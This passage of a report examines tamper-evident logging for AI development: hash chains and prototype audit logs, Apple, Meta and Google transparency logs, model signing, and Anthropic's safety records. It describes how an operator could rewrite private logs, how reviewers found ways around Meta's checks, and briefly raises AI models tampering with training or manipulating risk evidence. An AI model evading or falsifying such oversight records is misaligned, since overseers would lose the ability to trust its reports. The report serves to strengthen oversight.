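An auditor who reads the entries for this deployment can see that on 12 March the developer released the model to all users, although the waiver allowed only 5% of users and nobody had finished the test or approved a wider release. If the waiver had existed only in an email, the auditor would have found an approval followed by a deployment, with no sign of the 5% limit.

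Software could catch some breaches without an auditor. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding rules for particular sectors, such as one that requires an approval before any deployment. The release above satisfies that rule, so the developer would need a second rule that compares each rollout with the waiver's limit. This would work only if staff entered the limit in a fixed place, but the basic fields don't specify how the details are laid out.

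### What the library shows

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library to show that the design is practical. An engineer adds it to a training script with a couple of lines. The library then logs the start and end of training, each pass through the data, test results and saved versions of the model. Another component logs requests to a running model and the model's answers, mostly as hashes. Staff use a command-line program to enter approvals, waivers and statements, along with the name of the person responsible and the reasons. Everything goes into one text file, and a checking function recomputes the hashes.

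They describe the added effort as modest but give no measurements of speed or storage. They also report no tampering tests and no trials with working developers or auditors, leaving field studies to future research. The library shows that ordinary development software can produce such a log, but it is still unknown whether a company would keep it honestly or an auditor could use it under pressure.

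### Why a private hash chain falls short

The library links its entries in a hash chain:

```
hash 40  = SHA-256( entry 40  + hash 39 )
hash 41  = SHA-256( entry 41  + hash 40 )
...
hash 100 = SHA-256( entry 100 + hash 99 )
```

An operator that holds the only copy of such a chain can rewrite it. Here it would change "5%" to "100%" in entry 40 and recompute the 61 hashes from entry 40 to entry 100, which takes an ordinary laptop well under a millisecond. The rollout of 12 March would then appear to have had permission. Removing recent entries is even easier, because the first 56 entries already form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but this works only if the operator could not have rewritten it.

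A hash sent outside the company before the rewriting would expose it. Suppose the developer sent hash 50 to its auditor on 8 March. If the developer later alters entry 40, the auditor can ask for the first 50 entries, recompute the chain and get a different hash 50. Hash 39 wouldn't reveal the change because it doesn't depend on entry 40, and a hash sent after the alteration wouldn't reveal it either. The developer can still rewrite, without detection, any entries it has added since it last sent a hash.

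An operator that holds the signing key can also sign a rewritten chain, so signing doesn't solve this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of agents' records on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Even the top level doesn't require anyone outside to hold a hash, so a company could still rewrite a log that had earned that grade. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls agents' permissions from a separate machine and provides the latest hash for operators to store elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that only such an outside copy would expose a complete rewrite.

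A hash lodged with an auditor still gives outsiders much less information than CT does. The auditor can tell that something in the first 50 entries has changed, but not which entry or what it originally contained. CT's monitors download the entries themselves, so they would have the original to compare with the altered version.

### Four measured prototypes

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs for training pipelines, which may run on another company's machines. Each step runs inside a trusted execution environment. Atlas hashes the step's input and output files and signs a record of those hashes. The record also contains the hashes of the records for the inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. A signature on the finished model file alone would show only who published it. Atlas stores the records in a modified version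 of Rekor, the public log that falsify can also use.

Two of the other prototypes record what agents do. Zhang's *Right to History* is designed for agents on a person's own computer. The agents submit each action to a small program called PunkGo, which checks whether the action is allowed and adds an entry to a Merkle tree like CT's. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records more about each action, including what the agent proposed, which safety rules applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It chains the entries, groups them into trees of 100 and puts a hash covering each tree on a public blockchain.

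*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a system that logs the decisions of a filter that allows or blocks requests to an AI model. The system returns a signed receipt for each decision and later groups the records into signed trees.

| Prototype | Tested on | Cost | Attacks tested | Outside witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues | Fine-tuning of small language models | Under 8% added to training | None, security argued on paper | None |
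| Right to History, by Zhang | Up to 10,000 entries on one desktop computer | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action | An edited entry, forbidden actions, overspent budgets | None |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2, by Beshane | One simple text-matching filter on one computer | 0.14 milliseconds per request, or 16 if saved to disk first | Damaged, missing and repeated records, altered statements, false keys | None |
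| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | Up to 10,000 synthetic events, plus 38 from real coding agents | 0.048 milliseconds per event, plus blockchain fees | Edits, deletions, reordering, forks | Public blockchain |

The overhead is small compared with the agent actions being logged, which often take seconds. Part of Agent Flight Recorder's overhead is ordinary logging, which took 0.020 milliseconds by itself. The recorder's structured entries also made searching easier. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for safety-rule checks returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant. A search by field returned only the relevant entry.

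Beshane shows that a log is much slower when it saves each entry to disk before sending a receipt. The log handled about 27,000 requests a second in the main test when it sent receipts first, but only about 240 a second when it waited for the disk. More parallel workers didn't help, because the entries must have a single order and each save took about four milliseconds. The wait was 16 milliseconds with four workers in the queue and 32 with eight. If the log sends the receipt first, however, a power failure can destroy an entry for which someone already holds a receipt. Each receipt therefore states whether the entry was on disk when the log signed the receipt.

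CT's designers also chose to return a signed receipt quickly rather than provide a guarantee that takes longer. But a CT receipt is a promise to publish the entry, while the receipt in this system is a promise only to store it on the operator's own machine. Beshane admits that the software released for the system's first version didn't reproduce the performance reported in its paper. For the second version, Beshane preregistered the benchmark.

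PunkGo's proofs are small but slow to generate. Generating one from a log of 10,000 entries took 19 milliseconds because PunkGo loads the whole tree each time, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical. Other CT-style software avoids loading the whole tree, so this is an engineering fault that PunkGo could fix.

### What the attacks tested

Bindschaedler and colleagues tried each attack at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries and counted how often each version of their system detected it.

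| Attack | Hash chain only | With trees of 100 entries | With the blockchain as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Write a second history (a fork) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain did not detect changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. The trees did, because the recorder had already sealed that hash into a batch. These high scores depend on the attacker changing entries but leaving the other hashes alone. If the attacker recomputed all the hashes after an edit, the chain would never detect the change.

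The last row is most like the rewriting of entry 40. A second recorder wrote a complete alternative history with consistent hashes, and checks of the chain and the trees found nothing wrong. The fraud was detected only because the blockchain held hashes from the original history.

When Zhang edited the third of five entries directly in PunkGo's database, that entry's inclusion proof failed against the original top value. But Zhang excludes attackers with full control of the computer, who could rebuild the whole tree. The owner of a personal computer has that control. Owners can therefore use the log to check on their agents, but they can't use it alone to convince anyone else that they are honest.

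PunkGo also leaves forbidden attempts out of its log. In one test, it correctly rejected five actions outside an agent's permissions but recorded none of them. An investigator would probably want to know that an agent had kept trying to open forbidden files. Zhang replies that each attempt uses up some of the agent's budget, but in the design as described, PunkGo rejects a forbidden action before deducting anything from that budget.

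### Who holds the outside copy

Beshane describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2 as "a local evidence mechanism, not a transparency ecosystem". Its operator could show different histories to different people, or leave out records not yet sealed, unless clients compared what they had seen or an outside witness monitored the log. PunkGo can export signed tree heads for outsiders to keep, but the prototype doesn't send them to anyone.

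Atlas assumes that the log's operator is trustworthy and that model producers might cheat. This is reasonable if an independent organisation runs the log, but Spoczynski and colleagues expect that model vendors may run some logs themselves. Such a vendor would be trusted to keep the records used to check whether it had cheated. Atlas is the closest of the four prototypes to CT in that it checks a dataset or model file against the log before a step uses it, much as a browser checks a certificate for its timestamps.

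Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that Agent Flight Recorder's outside copy for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $6,885 in fees on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one event a second, an operator or intruder would have at most about 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before its batch was fixed, provided the operator didn't delay. Larger batches reduce fees but leave entries unprotected for longer.

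Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, recommends anchoring records of high-stakes decisions externally one at a time and routine ones in batches, which cuts the cost of anchoring by a factor of 10 to 100. The advice comes from a company with patent applications in this area, but it suits a developer that makes a few release decisions and logs millions of agent actions.

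Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain lets parties who have never agreed on a trusted intermediary check the same record. This is true of the hashes, but readers still have to learn from the operator which blockchain account belongs to its recorder. An operator with two accounts could keep two histories and send different readers to each. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties that can agree on an auditor beforehand, although they tested neither. A developer and its regulator could surely agree on an auditor. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a log of agents' work that relies on independent witnesses instead.

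### False entries

Suppose the test supplier had no outage. The cyberattack test was going badly, and the head of safety stopped it and wrote a false reason in entry 40. The developer lodges the hash outside the company within minutes. The entry will still pass every check years later, because a tamper-evident log preserves false statements as well as true ones. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for recording AI decisions, acknowledges that anyone with a valid key can sign a false report. Readers may also trust the false entry more because of the mathematics protecting it.

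Letting software write the entries removes some opportunities to lie. The test program wrote entry 39, so nobody had the chance to type 150 tasks instead of 60. But people still configure the software. In the Python library, the engineer types the model's name into the line of code that attaches the logger, and could log an older, weaker model's results under the new model's name. The full design by Ojewale and colleagues also records a hash of the model's files, which would expose the substitution if the auditor could hash the released model. Atlas makes such a substitution harder by computing the hashes alongside protected hardware.

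The reliability of an agent's log depends largely on whether the agent or separate software records its actions. PunkGo's agents run commands themselves and then submit hashes of the inputs and outputs. PunkGo checks that the hashes have the right format, but not that the files exist. Agent Flight Recorder intercepts the agent's calls to its tools, so it can record the command that ran instead of the agent's account of it. Even a good outside record contains many unsupported claims. *Hearsay* (2026) tested a log, kept outside the agent's own software, of everything that software exchanged with the model. Readers with this log answered questions about the agent's work no better than readers without it, and most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words.

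No software can capture why the head of safety granted the waiver, but a personal signature would at least tie the reason to someone. The Python library asks only for a typed name, so a colleague could enter the waiver in the head of safety's name. If a signature were required, the head of safety couldn't easily deny the waiver later and might hesitate to sign something false. This deterrent is plausible but untested, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest field experiments on whether the prospect of an audit changes behaviour. A signature is also weaker evidence if the company keeps its employees' keys and can sign for them.

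Comparison with other records is the best of these remedies because it can show that an entry is false. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work through an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires approval through a separate authorisation server before sending. The auditor compares three logs, written by the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway:

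- For one email, all three agree on the recipient and the attachment's hash, and the server recorded the approval four seconds before the gateway delivered the message.
- For another, the agent logged that a user had clicked to confirm in a chat window, but the server has no approval. The gateway delivered the email anyway, so the firm's claim is false, provided that the server's log is complete.
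- For a third, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, and the auditor can't reach a verdict.

An auditor could check entry 40 in the same way. The test supplier would know whether it had an outage on 2 March, and its bill might show how many tasks it ran. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists records that would help with larger questions, including unredacted minutes of the board's risk discussions and the change history of training code. It also suggests that auditors compare a company's deployments with its stated limits and look for decisions that its safety rules stopped or changed.

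Cross-checks work only if no single party can falsify all the records. In the email case, the firm's own departments supply all three logs. Comparing them might catch a misbehaving agent or a careless employee, but managers who wanted to deceive the auditor could have all three altered. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the outside service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt for it. The agent's owner could then invent a receipt only by colluding with the service. Receipts suit emails and purchases better than safety decisions, many of which involve nobody outside the company. Cross-checks also can't reveal an event that no one recorded.

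### From small tools to a frontier developer

Logging is already fast enough for release decisions, although the measurements come from small tests. A developer makes few such decisions, and a delay of 16 milliseconds is trivial in a process that takes weeks. Storing one hash a day with an auditor would take less than 12 kilobytes a year.

Agents' actions are harder to log, because a large developer may run many agents at once. If its agents took 100,000 actions a second and each log could save 240 a second, it would need more than 400 logs. An auditor would have to check that no log was missing and work out the order of events across them. The developer could instead save entries in groups, but might lose the latest group in a crash. Kao reports producing about 35,000 signed records a second on a single processor thread, which suggests that signing is less of a bottleneck than saving all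 the records safely in one order.

Atlas's figure of 8% is weak evidence of how much time logging would add to a frontier training run. The larger of its two tests adapted models with about two billion weights, while the GLM-5.1 model that Tinfoil hosted in a TEE has about 744 billion. Spoczynski and colleagues call their measurements preliminary. Much of the added time went into producing the records, so the percentage depends on how often a pipeline creates files to hash. They leave training across many protected machines to future work, and GPUs were only partly covered.

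Different companies' logs would also have to be compatible. When an outside programmer wrote software from the first version of Abak's specification, the text turned out to be ambiguous about which bytes to sign. Records that followed the wrong reading failed the official checks, even though nobody had tampered with them. The second version specifies the exact bytes, but no two outside teams have yet shown that one can verify Abak records the other produces.

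The attack tests are the weakest part of the evidence. Each designer chose which attacks to test, usually on a single computer. At a frontier developer, the person most likely to rewrite an entry is an administrator with legitimate access to the log, the signing keys and the software that writes the entries. No independent team with that access has tested any of the four prototypes.

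## Public logs that AI companies run for software and model files

An administrator at a company that processes private messages with AI could install server software that copies the messages, and nobody outside would notice. Apple, Meta and Google publish hashes of their server software partly to expose such a change. Apple's devices and the WhatsApp app automatically check for a log entry before they send any data, so these two systems are the closest to CT of any that AI companies have in use.

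### One request to Apple's servers

Suppose someone asks an iPhone a question that is too hard for the model on the phone. The phone can send it to Private Cloud Compute, a service that Apple announced in June 2024. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the request goes roughly as follows:

1. The phone asks which servers are free. The request reaches Apple through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address, and Apple's system replies with a small group of servers.
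2. Each server provides an attestation containing hashes of all the software it runs.
3. The phone checks whether those hashes match a release in a public transparency log.
4. If they do, the phone encrypts the question so that only those servers can read it. If they don't, it sends them nothing.
5. A server answers the question and deletes it.

If an Apple employee secretly installed altered software without logging it, phones would not send it users' questions, so the employee could not copy them. If the employee logged the altered version first, phones would accept it, but Apple could not later remove the entry without detection. A dishonest certificate authority faces the same constraint under CT.

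The log contains hashes, and Apple promises to publish the software itself separately within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant software updates are already available. Until then, researchers may know that a new version exists but not what it does. A CT log contains the whole certificate, so a domain owner can read it as soon as the entry appears. Malicious server software could do a lot of harm in 90 days, although the evidence would still be in the log afterwards.

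Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes tools that let researchers list the releases, check that the log is consistent, and download the software for each entry. Researchers can also start a release on an ordinary Mac with 16 gigabytes of memory, run demonstration models on it, and modify it to see how it responds. Apple has published the source code of some important parts, including the program that makes a phone require a log entry.

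Few people have a personal reason to study a server's operating system, so Apple offers up to $1 million to anyone who finds a way to take over a server remotely, and up to $100,000 for a way to run software that the attestation doesn't cover. Apple gave auditors and selected researchers access before it gave the public access, but its announcement doesn't include their findings.

Apple runs the log itself, and neither announcement names an outside witness. Apple could in principle create a split view by showing some phones a version of the log with an extra entry that researchers never see. Its own rules for other organisations' CT logs forbid this. The relay gives some protection, because Apple shouldn't be able to tell which phone is asking. To target one person, Apple would have to show the false version to many other people, and one of them might be a researcher who keeps a copy. This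 makes a split view riskier for Apple, but it isn't proof of one, as two conflicting signed tree heads would be.

### Meta's outside log keeper

WhatsApp has a similar system, called Private Processing, for tasks such as summarising unread messages, but another company, Cloudflare, keeps the log. Meta sends Cloudflare the hash of each new release, and Cloudflare records it and returns a signature. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, the app contains Cloudflare's public key, so it can check the signature itself. The app won't connect if the signature is missing or too old, or if the release is on a list of withdrawn versions that Meta republishes every three hours.

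Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, report 28 findings from 12 engineer-weeks of work, eight of them of high severity. They confirmed that the app refuses to connect to servers that show signs of tampering. But they also found several ways around the log:

- The app didn't check which of Meta's logs at Cloudflare an entry came from. A Meta engineer could have entered malicious software in a test log that nobody watched, and phones would have accepted it.
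- Cloudflare's signatures never expired, so an engineer could have reinstalled an old release with a known flaw.
- The servers checked their models and other private files against the log, but ignored the result. When Hess and colleagues altered a file, the check printed an error and the service started anyway.

Meta fixed all three. The mathematics of a log would not have prevented any of them, because the faults were in the software that was supposed to refuse. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, warns about this kind of mistake, in which people do only some of the necessary checks and assume they have verified the log.

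Cloudflare numbers and signs the entries but doesn't link them to one another. It could give one researcher a certain hash for entry 500 today and another researcher a different hash next year. Both signatures would be valid, so the researchers would discover the fraud only by comparing that entry. If each new list of withdrawn versions gets its own entry, the lists alone add eight entries a day, or 2,920 a year. Hess and colleagues point out that with a hash chain, the researchers could compare just the latest hash. They recommended a chain at first and a Merkle tree in the long run.

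Meta replied that an attacker would need the cooperation of two companies, and that future versions would not depend on trusting a third party. The October 2026 white paper still describes the log as a simple one without a Merkle tree. Needing both companies' cooperation is a real obstacle for a dishonest employee, but less so for a government that can serve legal orders on both.

Outsiders also see less of Meta's software than of Apple's. Meta releases its server programs to "eligible researchers" and keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private. Cloudflare also records hashes of the models and prompts, and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) confirms this for the prompts. A researcher can therefore see what day Meta changed the model but not what it changed.

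### Google's ledger and Google's key

Google launched its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes hashes of its server programs in a ledger before the programs handle any requests. The phone checks that the server has a secret key, not that its programs are in the ledger. Google issues the key after verifying the server's attestation internally, so if it gave the key to a server running an unlisted program, the phone would connect as usual. At launch, Private AI Compute therefore lacked the kind of enforcement that Google's Chrome browser applies to CT.

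Google hired NCC Group, another security firm, to review the design. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, which is described in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). They found that only Google and auditors it gave internal access could check whether its servers had been compromised. Google's instructions for auditors also didn't explain how to recognise the genuine signing keys, so the procedure would have accepted a false key.

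The reviewers concluded that users have strong protection against a malicious employee but not against Google as a whole, which could issue a false authorisation to altered software. They considered this power unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the models. That is true of its power over the chips, but if phones required a ledger entry, Google would have to publish evidence of the altered software or tamper with hardware, either of which is harder than issuing a false authorisation. Google said that later releases would let outside experts inspect the attestations.

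Since then, Google has agreed to host a service that follows Apple's stricter rule. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, announced that some of Apple's requests would run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple's devices would still trust only software that Apple had approved, and Apple would publish all of it. For the most sensitive components, attestation would depend on hardware from at least two independent vendors. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that the two companies also wrote open-source software for the host machines, so that outsiders can inspect that layer too. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

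The expansion also includes an append-only ledger of every machine in Google's data centres that handles Apple's requests. A log of software can't expose someone who extracts a chip's signing key and uses it to sign a false attestation that names a logged release. Hess and colleagues cite cheap published attacks of this kind on older AMD processors. They advised Meta to accept only chips in its own custody and to log those chips as well. Meta's white paper now lists authorised machines among the items Meta records.

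OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to run a comparable log for ChatGPT or Claude. Some small providers do use one. A public website, *Is private inference real yet?*, rechecks such providers' attestations every day and scores them, which makes it the closest thing in this field to a volunteer CT monitor.

### Signing model files

Small companies can use an existing public log instead of building their own. Tinfoil, a hosting company, uses Sigstore, a free public service for signing software. When Tinfoil changes its code, GitHub's servers compile it and sign an entry in Sigstore's log, called Rekor. The entry identifies the source code, its exact version and the build tools (Tinfoil, 2025). Customers' software then compares the server's attestation with the log. Customers still have to trust GitHub to compile the code honestly, at least until Tinfoil has reproducible builds.

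Model files can go through the same service. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025. It works in four steps:

1. The tool hashes every file of the model and lists the hashes next to the file names.
2. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address. Sigstore issues a certificate that names the account and expires after about ten minutes.
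3. The tool signs the list with a new key and then throws the key away, so there is nothing for a thief to steal later.
4. Rekor records the signature, the certificate and a hash of the list. The model itself stays out of the log.

Someone who downloads the model can hash the files again, compare them with the list, and check who signed it. The file names matter too. Meta's method for hashing its private files covered their contents and order but not their names. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could have added a harmless-looking file, then changed the names so that the server loaded it as a model. The overall hash would have stayed the same.

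Publishers also have a reason to monitor Rekor. A company can search it for signatures under its own accounts and find any it didn't make, much as a domain owner looks for false certificates.

Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. The signing tool also lets a company sign with its own key and skip Rekor, which leaves no public entry. Most programs that download or run models accept unsigned ones, so users are protected only if they remember to check. Cloudflare, which helps verify the code for the web version of WhatsApp, similarly says that if people had to compare hashes by hand, only a small technical minority would be protected.

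| Feature of CT | Apple | Meta | Google, at launch | Model signing with Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only with proofs | Yes | No, signed entries without links between them | A tamper-resistant ledger, but full checks need internal access | Yes |
| Readable by anyone | Yes, with the software up to 90 days later | Hashes yes, programs for eligible researchers, models and prompts no | Hashes only | Yes, though the model may be private |
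| Signed receipt before use | Log entry before any data arrives | Cloudflare's signature | Ledger entry, which phones don't check | Proof of the entry comes with the signature |
| Relying software refuses what is not logged | Yes | Yes | No, it refuses servers without Google's key | Rarely |
| Monitors with their own reason to look | Researchers, for bounties | Researchers, for bounties | Auditors hired by Google | Publishers, for misuse of their names |
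| Several independent logs or witnesses | No | One outside log keeper | No | One shared outside log |

### A valid hash of a bad model

Suppose a company replaces its summarising model with one that quietly leaves out news critical of the company, and logs the new model's hash before using it. The attestations match the log, so every check passes and every phone connects. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that even for ordinary software, attestation shows that the intended program is running but not that it is free of flaws or backdoors.

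Models are harder to inspect than software. A researcher who reads a server program may find the line that copies messages to disk, but nobody can tell from billions of weights what a model will leave out of a summary. Researchers would have to test the model, but Meta keeps its models private. The log also doesn't record why the company changed a model, who approved the change, or whether the new version had recently failed a test. A signature in Rekor has the same limits, since it shows only that an account at a certain company signed certain files.

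### Why a phone can refuse

Apple's devices can enforce their log because they only need to check whether two hashes are equal. The comparison takes a tiny fraction of a second, requires no judgement, and gives the same result on every device. The devices can also withhold the user's request, which Apple needs to provide the service.

Software can't check a safety decision by comparing two hashes. In the earlier example, the head of safety allowed a model's release to 5% of users with 90 cyberattack tasks unfinished, and a person had to judge whether that was reasonable. Software could still check that the right person had made the judgement. An outside auditor could examine a model and sign a statement naming its hash and the terms of release, and a public log could record the statement. Before running the model, other software would look for a valid statement with the same hash.

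This would divide the work much as CT does, with the auditor taking the certificate authority's role. A careless auditor could do as much damage as DigiNotar did, and nobody would be in a position to notice, as domain owners can in CT.

Someone would also have to refuse models that lack a statement. A cloud company, an app store or a large business customer could do this, and the registry proposals would put a similar duty on customers by law. Without a law, a cloud company would be turning away one of its biggest clients, and a developer with its own data centres wouldn't need the cloud company. Chrome can drop a certificate authority because websites can get certificates from another one. Millions of people may depend on a single AI model, so cutting it off would cause much more disruption.

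The rule would also need exceptions. A phone loses little by rejecting a server whose hash doesn't match, because it can try another. But a developer may have good reasons to release a model before every test is finished, such as replacing an older version that has a dangerous flaw. Developers in a hurry would be tempted to use any exception that allowed this. The rule also couldn't be enforced on a model that a developer uses only inside the company, because no outside device would be involved that could refuse it.

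## What frontier developers record about their own safety work

When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders learn about it from the records the company chooses to publish. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a dated history of its safety plans and intends to keep a much fuller record for itself.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last revised on October 19, 2026, Anthropic (2026) aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by January 1, 2027. AI software would search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both employees and AI models. Anthropic wants to know if anyone has stolen a model, sabotaged it or tampered with its training.

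Anthropic describes the goal only as "moving toward" such a state, so partial records might count as success. About ten weeks before the deadline, its list of changes to the roadmap had no entry on this goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which introduced the roadmap in February, describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" but public targets against which the company will grade its progress. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust".

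Records meant to catch insiders also need protection from them, because an administrator or an AI model with permission to edit the records could remove its own traces. The public summary of the goal doesn't mention hashes, copies held outside the company or how long Anthropic will keep the records. Anthropic warns of similar tampering in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it says that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, they might have manipulated key evidence.

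### Who can read the records

Anthropic removes trade secrets and details of its defences from the public roadmap. All full-time employees see the full text, and so do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can elect board members. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, sets out what Anthropic does with several other records:

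| Record | Who sees it inside the company | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports, every three to six months | In full, at least 200 staff, the board and the Trust | A redacted version that discloses each redaction |
| Decisions to use certain powerful models internally | The officer responsible for the policy, who approves them | An explanation in a later Risk Report |
| Staff reports that the company broke the policy | Those who receive them, with quarterly updates to the board | A notice in serious cases, if Anthropic chooses |
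| Yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures | Not specified | No promise to publish |

Employees are the closest thing here to CT's monitors, because they can compare the full text of a report with the public version and complain about a misleading redaction. In February, Anthropic promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. In July, it narrowed that promise to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for other staff with regular clearance. It explained in the policy's change log that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

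Outside reviewers can also read a nearly complete Risk Report. Anthropic has to bring them in only when the report covers a model that it thinks could double the pace of AI progress and the redactions are so heavy that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, which asks them to publish their comments, including their view of the redactions, within 30 days. They can check the company's reasoning, but they work from the report and Anthropic's answers to their questions, so they would struggle to notice a decision that the company had left out.

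### Twelve changes and an archive

Anthropic's list of changes to the roadmap has twelve entries, dated April 2 to October 19, 2026. A separate page, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), keeps the earlier wordings. Anthropic set eight goals in February and has done all the grading itself, marking four as completed, retiring one and leaving three open.

The archive lets readers check some of Anthropic's descriptions of its own policy changes. On July 10 the company reported that it had "clarified" when it must publish changes to Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave. The old wording gave it 90 days from an internal update. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the updated text, which could be months later. Readers who compare the two versions can see that the clarification also loosened the commitment.

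Some entries record problems or discontinued work. In October, Anthropic retired its goal of checking more systematically that Claude's training and behaviour match the constitution. It had compared a sample of its training data with the document but no longer does so routinely, because this found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended.

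Other entries give results without the evidence behind them. Anthropic reports that its automated system for finding ways around its safeguards matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Readers can't yet examine the submissions, though Anthropic plans to publish more detail later.

Anthropic keeps similar histories for other documents. In April it published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, and three days later it added a changelog. One entry clarifies that testers had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system. The correction is substantial because a reader of the original might have placed too much confidence in the test.

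After its policy's first year, Anthropic also reported four cases in which it had fallen short of the letter of the rules. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal, and then doubled the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. Outsiders could hardly have found these lapses on their own, and they cannot tell whether the list was complete.

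### The missing September 15

Like a transparency log, the change list is public and dated, and Anthropic adds to it over time. But Anthropic could delete an entry and renumber the rest, and the list would still look complete to a new reader. There is no sign that it has done this. With CT, anyone who had kept an earlier tree head could detect such a deletion.

A date error in Anthropic's roadmap shows why old copies matter. In May, Anthropic postponed part of its security research to September 30, but its online roadmap in June gave both September 15 and September 30 as target dates. On July 29 the company corrected this and recorded it in the list as a typing error. The archive now shows the May 5 version of the goal with only the September 30 date.

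The error was trivial and Anthropic disclosed it, but the archived "version" isn't quite what the company published at the time. If the July entry disappeared, only someone with a copy from before the correction could prove that the text had changed. That copy would be weaker evidence than a CT tree head, which carries the log's signature, because anyone can edit a saved web page and the company could deny that the copy was genuine. Copies from several independent web archives would be harder to dismiss.

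The change list clearly has only one of CT's six features, public readability, though with redactions. Critics and researchers read it for their own reasons, but no outside witness signs it, and Anthropic can act on a change without first getting a receipt. No software rejects a model because the company missed a goal or forgot to record one.

Anthropic already uses hashes for another kind of confidential record. When it finds a flaw in someone else's software, it publishes a hash of the details in a public ledger before telling the software's maintainers, and adds more information as the disclosure proceeds. The hash commits Anthropic to those details, but the date is less reliable, because it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. An independent timestamp would fix this, and the same method would work for a release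 decision or a waived test.

### Checking which model gave an answer

One of the completed goals was to build a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a particular set of weights. Anthropic set the goal in April, with a deadline of September 30. It worried that skilled attackers might get into its systems and alter a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals.

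In October, Anthropic reported that the prototype runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic. The signatures have caught one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification", because the old name suggested only one of several methods that could give the assurance it wants.

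Signing a model's answers and checking its weights solve different problems. If an attacker replaced the weights on one server and left everything else alone, the server would still sign the altered model's answers, and the signatures would show only that nobody had changed the text in transit. To detect the replacement, Anthropic would have to compare the answers with what the original weights would produce. Its update gives neither the method for doing this nor an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how small a change to the model the prototype would catch.

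A check like this could make an audit trail much more useful by tying each logged answer to the exact model that produced it. So far the check protects Anthropic against attackers, but because Anthropic runs it, the public gets no protection against the company. In the double-blind pilot at Google DeepMind, by contrast, the evaluators checked the hardware's attestation themselves before sending any prompts.

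### Twelve frameworks compared

Other developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they assess dangerous abilities and decide on releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each company a percentage on each criterion, with a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

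Four of the criteria bear directly on records and outside checks. These are the scores of six large developers, including xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division:

| Developer | Internal audit | Outside audit | Promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings | Public disclosure of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
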